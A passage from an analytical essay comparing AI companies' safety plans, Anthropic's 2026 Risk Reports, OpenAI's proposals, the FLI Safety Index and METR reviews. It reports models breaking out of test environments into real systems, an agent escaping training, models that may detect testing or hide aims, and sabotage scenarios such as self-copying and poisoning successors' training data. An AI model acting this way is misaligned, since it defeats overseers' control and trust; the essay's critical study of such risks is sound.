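- **Security.** Which protections will take years to build, and has the company started on them?
- **Stopping.** Have its leaders agreed on what they would have to see before they paused development, and is anybody looking for it?

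He also wants each company to say where it thinks the danger comes from, how large it is, how much the company will spend on safety and how much risk it is prepared to take. If its leaders accept much more risk than the average employee, the employees should know. A company that relies on several layers of protection should have evidence that they don't all fail in the same situations, for the same reason that CERN's three arguments were better than one.

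Hobbhahn admits that his own plan does not meet this standard. He compares it to at least putting brakes on a car, and points out that it contradicts itself, since a company that won't wait more than three months may not pay extra for readable reasoning either. Writing the plan down exposed this contradiction, and MIRI's main argument for written plans in 2022 was that they reveal such problems. A reader noticed that the plan also leaves out steps such as showing officials what the models can do, or deciding how other companies should act if one pulls far ahead, because it assumes that governments will not step in. A plan should state any assumption it relies on about whether governments will act.

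Hobbhahn proposed that companies explain the plan to their decision-makers first, then in confidence to outside experts, and then to the public. He expected press offices to resist the last step, but thought the people a technology will affect should be able to see why they should or shouldn't expect it to be safe. He considered the safety frameworks of the time a good start but not detailed enough. Companies have since published much longer documents.

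### Putting a number on losing control

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, the physicist who helped to correct the collider argument, called on companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence before they build it. He called this probability the "Compton constant", after Compton's figure of three in a million. Tegmark hoped that if several companies did the calculation and agreed, governments would have the political will to adopt common safety rules. He and three of his students at MIT had been modelling how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, and his own estimate of the constant was above 90 percent.

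The obvious objection is that companies would make the numbers up, as Compton probably did if Bethe was right. Suppose a company tries to do better by multiplying three probabilities: that its model tries to escape control, that the safeguards miss the attempt, and that nobody can stop the model afterwards. Its experts might reasonably put the first anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, the second from 5 to 50, and the third from 10 to 50. The product is then between 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 13, so a company that wanted a comforting figure could choose one that its experts wouldn't call unreasonable.

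*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the best reply to this objection. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, had warned against the launch. They had no large set of trials to rely on either. Probabilities in risk management are often rough and disputed, but people have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but the *Challenger* engineers could at least examine damaged seals from earlier flights, while much of the AI calculation would rest on opinion alone.

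Rough numbers are still useful if the company shows how it got them. In the three ranges above, the experts disagree most about whether the model would want to escape, so research would help most there. Critics can also see which number to dispute. A bare figure of 1 in 20,000 gives researchers and critics no such guidance, and it looks far more scientific than it is. Tegmark's own figure also needs an account of how he got it, since Ord and colleagues warn that people who set out to show that something is dangerous can be as biased as those who set out to show that it is safe.

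Compton's sentence contained two numbers, an estimate of the risk and a limit on it. The estimate was worthless, but the limit showed how much risk to the whole world he would accept to build the bomb during a war. A company can choose and state its own limit without any data, and the public can then say whether it agrees.

A company can also make predictions that people can check before any catastrophe. Ord and colleagues point out that a theory that predicts rare disasters often also predicts smaller, more common ones, which anyone can count. A developer could forecast how many times its agents will break out of a test environment in the next six months, or how many weeks outside testers will need to get past a new filter. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face would then help show how well the company understands its own models. Nobody should trust its forecast of a large failure if its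 forecasts of small ones are wrong by a factor of ten.

### A checklist for readers

A quick way to test any sentence in a safety plan is to ask what event in the next year could show it to be false. If none could, the sentence is a statement of intent. A company with no solution can still write a sentence that passes, such as "We cannot yet tell whether a model is hiding its aims, and until we can, we will not let one work on its successor without human review."

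| Subject | Statement of intent | Testable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "We work to prevent misuse." | Names the harm, the model, the use and the period |
| Limit | "We will keep risks acceptable." | States the highest risk the company will accept, in a document older than the test results |
| Evidence | "We test rigorously." | Gives the number of attempts and failures, and says who the testers were and how hard they tried |
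| Argument | "Our tests show that the model is safe." | Explains why the tests resemble what a real attacker, or a scheming model, would do |
| Assumptions | "We are confident in our approach." | Lists what has to be true and marks the weakest step |
| Error | "Our analysis is robust." | Estimates the chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk if it is |
| Backup | "We use many layers of defence." | Shows that the layers don't fail in the same situations |
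| Stopping | "We will pause if necessary." | Names the result that would stop the work, the person who decides and the deadline |
| Remaining risk | "No technology is free of risk." | Says what danger is left and who accepted it |
| Forecasts | "We will learn as we go." | Predicts smaller failures by a certain date, then publishes the score |
| Gaps | "More research is needed." | Says which parts of the plan do not exist yet, and what the company will not do without them |

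## Judging the answers companies have published

Anthropic has come closest to publishing an answer that outsiders can test, though both the company and its critics have found faults in it. OpenAI has published a general strategy and, more recently, has proposed limits that do not yet have numbers. Most other large developers explain less, and several have published no safety framework.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

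Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, covers four dangers. It mostly concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Danger | Evidence about the model | Safeguards | Remaining risk, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organization that uses it, for example by altering safety research | Audits found no consistent dangerous goals, and the model seemed too poor at deception to have fooled them | Monitoring of internal use; security controls; alignment audits | Very low but not negligible |
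| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | It does long software tasks well but is far from replacing research teams | Watching for new abilities and dangerous goals | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | It knows a great deal of biology and chemistry | Filters; vetting of users exempt from them; rewards for finding weaknesses; protection of model weights | Very low but not negligible |
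| Better-funded teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | It cannot yet give such teams much help | Watching for new abilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each risk, Anthropic asked how much its own models add to the danger from other companies' models, and how high the danger would be if every company had similar models and practices. The second question matters more to the public, because a company can truthfully call its own contribution small even when the total danger is alarming.

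None of the ratings has a number, though, so a reader can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Anthropic also concluded that its work so far benefits society on balance, because staying in business lets it do useful things such as informing the world about AI. A reader can hardly check that conclusion without knowing how much risk Anthropic weighed against those benefits.

The second report, published in August, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. Its rating for automated research apparently rose to low too, since Anthropic had called that risk very low in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, says instead that this rating "stays" at low, and that Anthropic is less sure of it because the models are now too capable for the best tests.

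Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. The main idea is that a model capable of serious sabotage would probably show signs of it. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm without revealing it in their reasoning or actions. It also thinks that the faults it knows about do little harm, and that a serious unknown fault affecting the model in many situations is very unlikely. It expects its safeguards to prevent most of the harm from any faults that appear only in certain situations. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, the report treats the other two dangers less formally.

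Numbered claims let a critic accept one and reject another. The blogger Zvi assessed all eight claims in a review also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*. Zvi agreed that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but rejected the claim that Anthropic had considered enough kinds of sabotage. Anthropic examined eight kinds, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself to outside computers. Zvi objected that a company learns little about how it would cope with an unlisted danger by preparing for eight it has listed. The list would be better evidence if someone else had written it after Anthropic chose its safeguards.

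Zvi's other main objection was to the claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. On 30 July the company had disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment had left them online. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it found these incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and that the search missed some transcripts. Those included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

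These incidents do not refute the ratings, since none was secret sabotage of the kind the reports describe. But Anthropic had overlooked conduct that no model was trying to hide. In one case it did so for about seven months, and the model involved was the one the February report had focused on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Zvi also notes that Anthropic itself admits many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. The argument therefore rests on fewer independent claims than the eight it lists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later examined the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"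 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The worst news in August was that Anthropic's filters, the first safeguard it listed against biological weapons in February, had not been running on the platforms where paid contractors rate and converse with its models. According to the news article *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had kept both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests off from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly, and Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

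Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The result is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well one model recognises dangerous biology, and the search took place after the contractors had received their answers.

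In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" on the assumption that the filters were on wherever they needed to be. That assumption was the kind of flaw in a safety argument that Ord and colleagues warned about. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the mistake and lowering its verdict on the earlier period. Zvi had doubted the value of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it could have kept quiet.

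The reports still leave out important parts of an answer. They estimate the danger from current models, including an unreleased one called Model 2, but not from the more capable models Anthropic expects to build. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Zvi wanted a forecast of what will happen as such scores rise. Anthropic also doesn't treat cyberattacks as one of its main catastrophic dangers because it considers them not catastrophic enough by themselves. That reasoning is harder to accept after a summer in which AI agents broke into several organizations.

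### OpenAI's 2025 strategy

OpenAI's 2025 answer, *How we think about safety and alignment*, is shorter and more general. It describes three ways AI could go wrong: people misuse it, it acts against human intentions, or it changes society too quickly. The possible results range from harm to one person to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

OpenAI's strategy depends on its view of how AI will develop. It once thought AGI would arrive in a single jump, so it was very cautious with early models and at first held back GPT-2, which was weak by later standards. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe. So it releases models gradually, studies what happens, and relies on several layers of safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail before anyone was hurt.

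OpenAI still hopes to use AI to align AI much smarter than people, as it planned in 2022. As evidence that this might work, it cites experiments in which AI-written criticism helped people notice flaws, and others in which its o1 model used reasoning to improve its own alignment. But it admits, in the most informative sentence on the page, that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". OpenAI does not estimate the chance that the approach will fail, or name a result that would make it give up.

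### MIRI's reply as a worked critique

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* shows how to examine an answer like this one. Its sole author, who was not speaking for everyone at MIRI, welcomed the page and OpenAI's request for criticism, then made three objections.

OpenAI treats continuous progress in AI as a reason to think that trial and error will be safe. In AI forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the trend that people would have predicted from past data, however steep that trend is. But OpenAI also expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. People might predict a change that large and still be unable to manage it.

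OpenAI could answer that it means small steps between one model and the next, and that people can learn useful lessons from small steps even when they come quickly. That would justify the word, but the company would then have to show that people will have time to learn each lesson before the next step. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, also doubts that the lessons will apply to later models, because a sufficiently capable model might stop behaving as earlier ones did.

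The author's second objection was that OpenAI had left out difficulties it already knew about. OpenAI cites its June 2022 research on AI-written criticism as a safety method that improves as models do. A year after that research, the company announced that its current alignment techniques would not work for superintelligence, because people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI also recommends secure containment and remote monitoring, but Altman wrote in 2015 that he was not very optimistic about such measures except against accidental errors.

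The first example is less damaging than the author suggests. OpenAI developed AI-written criticism partly because people struggle to supervise capable models unaided, so the later warning explains why it wanted the method and does not show that the method fails. Readers still needed to know about the warning. Altman's doubts about containment are a bigger problem, because OpenAI does not explain why it became more confident.

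In the same part of the reply, the author compared OpenAI's talk of uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer and with a 1997 Mobil advertisement about gaps in climate science. The comparison is unfair in one way, because the tobacco companies disputed a danger while OpenAI raised one. But OpenAI, Mobil and the tobacco companies all used uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

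The third objection is the most important. OpenAI's plan needs an AI system that is clever enough to solve the alignment problem but not clever enough to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Nobody knows whether AI will reach the first level of ability before the second, or how far apart the two are. If they come in the wrong order, or very close together, the plan fails and there may be no second attempt. The author therefore thinks the burden of proof is on OpenAI, not its critics.

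A defender of OpenAI might say that AI doesn't need to solve the whole problem at once. Models too weak to be dangerous might each do a little useful safety research, which would make the next models safer. This is plausible, and the company could test it by publishing which alignment problems its models have solved and which they have failed at. It could also stop development if safety research falls behind. Without something like this, outsiders cannot tell whether the plan is working.

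The author also asked OpenAI to state the risk of extinction plainly, explain why it disagrees with people who think alignment is extremely hard, and stop racing to build superintelligence. OpenAI could have met the first two requests quickly, but the third would require it to change its business.

### OpenAI's November 2026 proposal

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. They want limits on AI's capability that change over time, and they want a company to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold.

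To measure capability, they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores.

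Perplexity has the advantage that anyone with access to a model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it. But two models with the same perplexity may have very different aims, and one that can use tools and work for days can do more harm than one that only answers questions. OpenAI itself says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which perplexity doesn't measure.

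Constantin notes that OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh about the intentions behind it but right about its effect so far, since no company can break a limit that hasn't been set at a number. OpenAI had just published its own scores, so it could at least have offered a provisional number for others to dispute.

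The company also left society the hardest choice, how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Years earlier, OpenAI had likewise written in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way for them to do so. The 2026 proposal doesn't describe one either. Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* that Pachocki had argued in September that AI laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone.

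The best evidence that OpenAI means what it says is that it has already stopped work once for safety reasons. By its own account, OpenAI responded to an agent's escape from a training environment by halting both the training and the testing of its strongest models in September, at a real cost to its competitive position. This makes it more believable when it says it might stop again. The public would learn more from the episode if OpenAI stated as a rule what kind of escape leads to a pause and what has to happen before work resumes.

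### Nine companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison with the other developers. The institute is an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts then gave the companies grades from A to F. These are some of the results:

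| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | D- | F | F |

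"Existential safety" means how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. On the American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and a D is worth 1, Anthropic scored 2 points lower on existential safety than on sharing information, Google DeepMind 1.7 points lower and OpenAI 1.4 points lower. A company can therefore be fairly open and still have no credible plan. The existential safety grade also gives credit for safety research and for supporting outside researchers, so a company could earn its D+ with a strategy that deserved less.

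**Google DeepMind** has extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and has made commitments on monitoring. The institute found that the company's thresholds still need to be measurable, so outsiders cannot easily tell when it has reached one. It is also unclear which internal body could halt a release against the executives' wishes. The institute also says the leadership's reassuring public statements do not match its commercial conduct or its positions on legislation, and makes the same criticism of OpenAI and xAI.

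**Meta** has published more detail about how it identifies dangers, added provisions on loss of control, and pays people who find weaknesses connected with catastrophic risk. But its framework has no audit mechanism. Its written whistleblowing policy looks reasonable, but the institute says Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company.

**xAI**, Elon Musk's company, has published a framework, but the institute found no procedure connecting the framework's danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Zvi recalls Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. In Feakins and colleagues' terms, such a company has no risk owner. This was the first time since the index began that xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

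The Chinese developers in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published no safety frameworks. Z.ai is the most open of the three. It was the only one to answer the survey, and it has some arrangements for responding to incidents. Alibaba Cloud has disclosed more than the other two about its models' tendency to misbehave. The reviewers complained that these companies leave existential safety to the government, which the index calls "complete passivity". Chinese companies work under binding national rules, and the institute gave the reviewers a summary of those rules so they would not judge the companies by Western habits of publishing. Obeying a regulator is a safeguard, but people outside China are also at risk, and they cannot see what a Chinese company has told its regulator, just as people outside America cannot see what OpenAI has told the White House.

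### How much to trust the grades

In October 2025, the institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build it safely and control it. The institute's co-founder, Max Tegmark, expects people to lose control of superintelligence. The index has ten indicators of information sharing, including whether a company endorsed the October statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company that sincerely disagrees with a ban can therefore lose marks under "information sharing", a heading that sounds neutral.

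This matters less for the existential grades, where the indicators concern strategy, monitoring and research. But the institute chose the experts, and some were already well-known advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators within an area, and some didn't grade every area. The institute published the averages but kept individual grades private, so outsiders can't tell whether a D+ came from broad agreement or from one expert's B and another's F.

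The institute also had to take companies at their word, and admits that it can't easily distinguish a bad strategy from a good one that a company keeps secret. Its Fs for silent companies therefore show that they have given outsiders little reason for confidence, but not that they have no safeguards. The index's evidence ends on 3 June, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's August report, the summer's incidents or OpenAI's November proposal.

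*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) used a more detailed method and reached a similar result. It scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate, named the capability at which it would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown dangers.

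The two assessments are not fully independent, because Stelling and colleagues work with SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the institute used in its own grading of frameworks. The study also scored only what companies had written, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing anything else. But scoring 65 separate criteria relies less on a reviewer's general impression than assigning a letter grade does, and a company that disagrees can say which criterion is wrong. The 52 percent figure is especially hard to excuse because each practice behind it had already been adopted by at least one company.

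### The weakened promises to pause

Some of the documents that Stelling and colleagues scored changed soon afterward. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they came close to a danger threshold. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had damaged safety frameworks generally.

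Anthropic's case is the best documented. In 2024 it described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. This was a promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now publishes one list of safeguards that it expects to put in place whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

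Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

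Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for, a close race against a careless rival, because Anthropic wouldn't have a significant lead and not all its competitors would have strong safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Its reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's work adds a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and its rivals' work adds an independent 5 percent. The total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 5.95 percent. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 5 percent. Pausing makes the world more dangerous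 only if it raises the rivals' risk above 5.95 percent, an increase of about a fifth.

A pause by Anthropic could increase the risk from its rivals. They might copy fewer safety methods if Anthropic were no longer developing them, or governments might lose a company willing to argue for regulation. But a pause might also lower that risk, by relieving some of the pressure on rivals or by alarming a government into acting. Anthropic explains how a pause could increase the risk but doesn't estimate by how much. Every company that considers itself more careful than the rest can also make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

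In 2026 some of the same companies spoke more favourably about pausing together. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the institute points out that all of these statements supported a pause only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at once under identical terms that outsiders could verify. No company offered to go first, or said what should trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

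OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September without waiting for anyone else, so a company with a weaker pledge may still stop. But the public can't count on the company to do so, and has to hope that the people in charge will make the right decision under pressure.

### When revising a plan breaks a promise

Companies should be able to change their plans. Zvi points out that if they can never loosen a rule, they will not dare to write strict ones. Anthropic has always called its policy a living document, and OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

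Some revisions are clearly honest responses to what a company has learned about the danger. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It had come to believe that abilities at the level it had first considered did not require them. The same revision also tightened the rules by adding a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

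A pledge to pause is different because it is meant to hold even when keeping it hurts the company. Zvi describes the original idea as "if-then commitments", in which a company agrees in advance to take a certain step if a certain thing happens. People act on such pledges. An engineer may join the company because of one, and a legislator may decide that a law can wait. In ordinary life, only the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. The public heard Anthropic's promise, but the company's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

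Anthropic could fairly reply that anyone who read the words "living document" had warning of changes of detail, and perhaps of large changes that follow from new evidence about the danger. The reply is much weaker as a defence of dropping the pause. If the company was always free to drop its central commitment when competition made it hard to keep, the public never learned much from it, and Anthropic should not have received credit for it. Several companies were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of the policy, so competition was not new, and people make a promise like this one because they expect rivals to tempt them to break it.

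It counts in Anthropic's favour that it changed the rule openly, with its reasons, and did so when, by its own account, no developer had yet had to pause while others moved ahead. If a company loosens a rule just before releasing a model that would violate it, people may suspect that it did so to make the sale. Anthropic's moral argument also deserves an answer, because nobody should keep a promise that would harm the people it was meant to protect. If pausing alone really would raise the total risk, the public would be better off without the old pledge.

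The change in February broke a promise, and whether Anthropic was justified depends on a claim about its rivals that it has not yet supported with evidence. This is more serious than an ordinary update, though much less serious than dropping the pledge silently. The August report raised a similar but smaller issue. Anthropic had reworded its thresholds for automated research and for new biological weapons, and Zvi worried that the weapons threshold now covers only models that can replace scarce human experts. Zvi expects that when a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will rewrite the threshold. Zvi thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because people in a hurry to release a product will always find a reason to make an exception.

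A company can prevent much of this trouble by saying in its first plan which parts it may revise freely, which it intends as promises, and what evidence would justify changing a promise. It could also commit to a delay before any weakening takes effect. If Brackwater pledged to announce such changes to its release rules six months in advance, it could still correct a foolish rule, but it could not loosen one in time to release a finished model that the rule blocked.

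## Checking the answer from outside and from within

Most of what the public knows about a developer's safeguards comes from the developer. Its employees can contradict it, and so can outside reviewers, who see unpublished material if the company lets them. But employees may hold back to keep their jobs, and reviewers may hold back so that they are invited again.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's reports

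METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's safety reports in spring 2026. The March review covered a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and the May review covered the part of the February risk report about automated research. METR had already tried the method on older models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

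The March review took three weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the steps:

1. On 11 February Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, including five passages that it planned to remove from the public version. It also shared a draft critique by its own stress-testing team.
2. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, in a shared chat channel and in comments on the document. Some questions took several exchanges.
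3. On 25 February METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review.
4. Anthropic revised its report and sent METR the new version on 3 March.
5. METR wrote a second review, of the revised text, and the next day submitted both reviews to Anthropic for a check before publication.

For each of the report's main claims, METR rated how well Anthropic had reasoned and how clearly it had presented the evidence, then said whether it agreed with the claim. METR could agree with a claim it thought was poorly argued, because a weak argument may have a true conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems in the reasoning.

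One problem was that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model could hardly have hidden dangerous goals from the tests. The other main problem was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. METR wanted predictions that a test could prove false, such as which long tasks the model would fail.

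Anthropic's private answers did not always reassure METR. Anthropic told METR that one experiment, on how well the model could carry out a hidden task, had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected flaws.

Anthropic said it removed text if publishing it would make misuse easier, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. METR thought all five redactions were reasonable, though it would have published some of the information in one of them. It accepted the label "intellectual property" for four, although one of these contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for public safety, and METR suggested a fuller label because the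 redaction also protected the company's own security.

METR did not assess whether the report should have included the other things Anthropic told it privately. This is a gap in the method, because a company can avoid justifying a redaction by never writing an awkward fact into the report.

After Anthropic's revision, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, including one that Anthropic's argument considered only one stage of training as a likely source of dangerous goals. The two main problems remained. METR recommends that people read its review of the original version. This is good advice, because the second review alone doesn't show how much an outsider had to correct.

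### The survey of sixteen employees

METR's May review shows that a reviewer can learn more by asking about the same evidence twice. Anthropic had based its view of automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

In March METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic said the five changed their minds after it contacted them. For the May review METR saw the survey questions and summaries of those conversations, and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate report would have said that 15 people thought it less than 50 percent likely and one had not answered.

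METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found worse problems with the survey's design. The most reassuring answer available was "less than 50 percent", so someone who put the chance at 45 percent gave the same answer as someone who put it at zero. The title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers suggested more danger. METR had no reason to think it pressed them hard, but some of the other 11 might have misunderstood the question too, and checking only the alarming answers would leave their mistakes uncorrected.

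METR also objected that AI could be dangerous before it fully replaced researchers. If AI ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

METR found the report's evidence "inadequate" for its conclusion and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen nothing else. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. In March, METR had similarly said that weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident.

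That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A review that relies on it can show that the release turned out to be safe, but not that the company had good grounds for the decision. If a model could cause a catastrophe, waiting a few months after release to see what happened would be a dangerous way to check that decision.

Anthropic accepted some of the criticism. METR expected the company to correct the miscounted answer and removed that objection from its updated review. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish its verdict without redactions, although their agreement let Anthropic veto the whole review. METR wants future agreements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block publication.

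### Cotra's case for evidence first

By September 2026, many people wanted outside groups to verify AI companies' safety claims and their promises to slow down. That month, Cotra (2026) argued in the essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside verification was premature because the claims were too vague to verify. Anthropic's claim that risk is "very low" is an example, since nothing short of a disaster would clearly contradict it.

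Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at those tests. No company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control.

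Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone sets out to verify things. Investigators would work like scientists, by thinking of ways a system might be dangerous and finding many ways to test each idea. They should also publish as much of their evidence as possible, a principle she calls evidence transparency. She expects three benefits:

- **Companies could learn from each other.** They find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they mostly learn from what others publish, which is seldom detailed enough to copy.
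- **Outside scientists could join the debate about safety standards.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everybody else, but have less to gain than company employees from rapid progress, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.
- **People could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good. Published evidence makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

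Cotra admits that perfect transparency is impossible. Investigators have limited time, and companies will insist on removing trade secrets. Readers still have to trust that the investigators are not lying about what they saw.

She has a stake in this because her employer, METR, does the kind of work she recommends and would get more of it if companies agreed. The third benefit she lists partly offsets this concern, since it would also expose METR's mistakes.

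The stronger objection is that some important claims are already simple enough to check. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. Someone with access and a list of the places where the filters should have been running could discover this without new science. Cotra herself calls verification valuable, and there is no reason to postpone the easy checks while scientists work on the difficult ones.

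### The Hugging Face investigation

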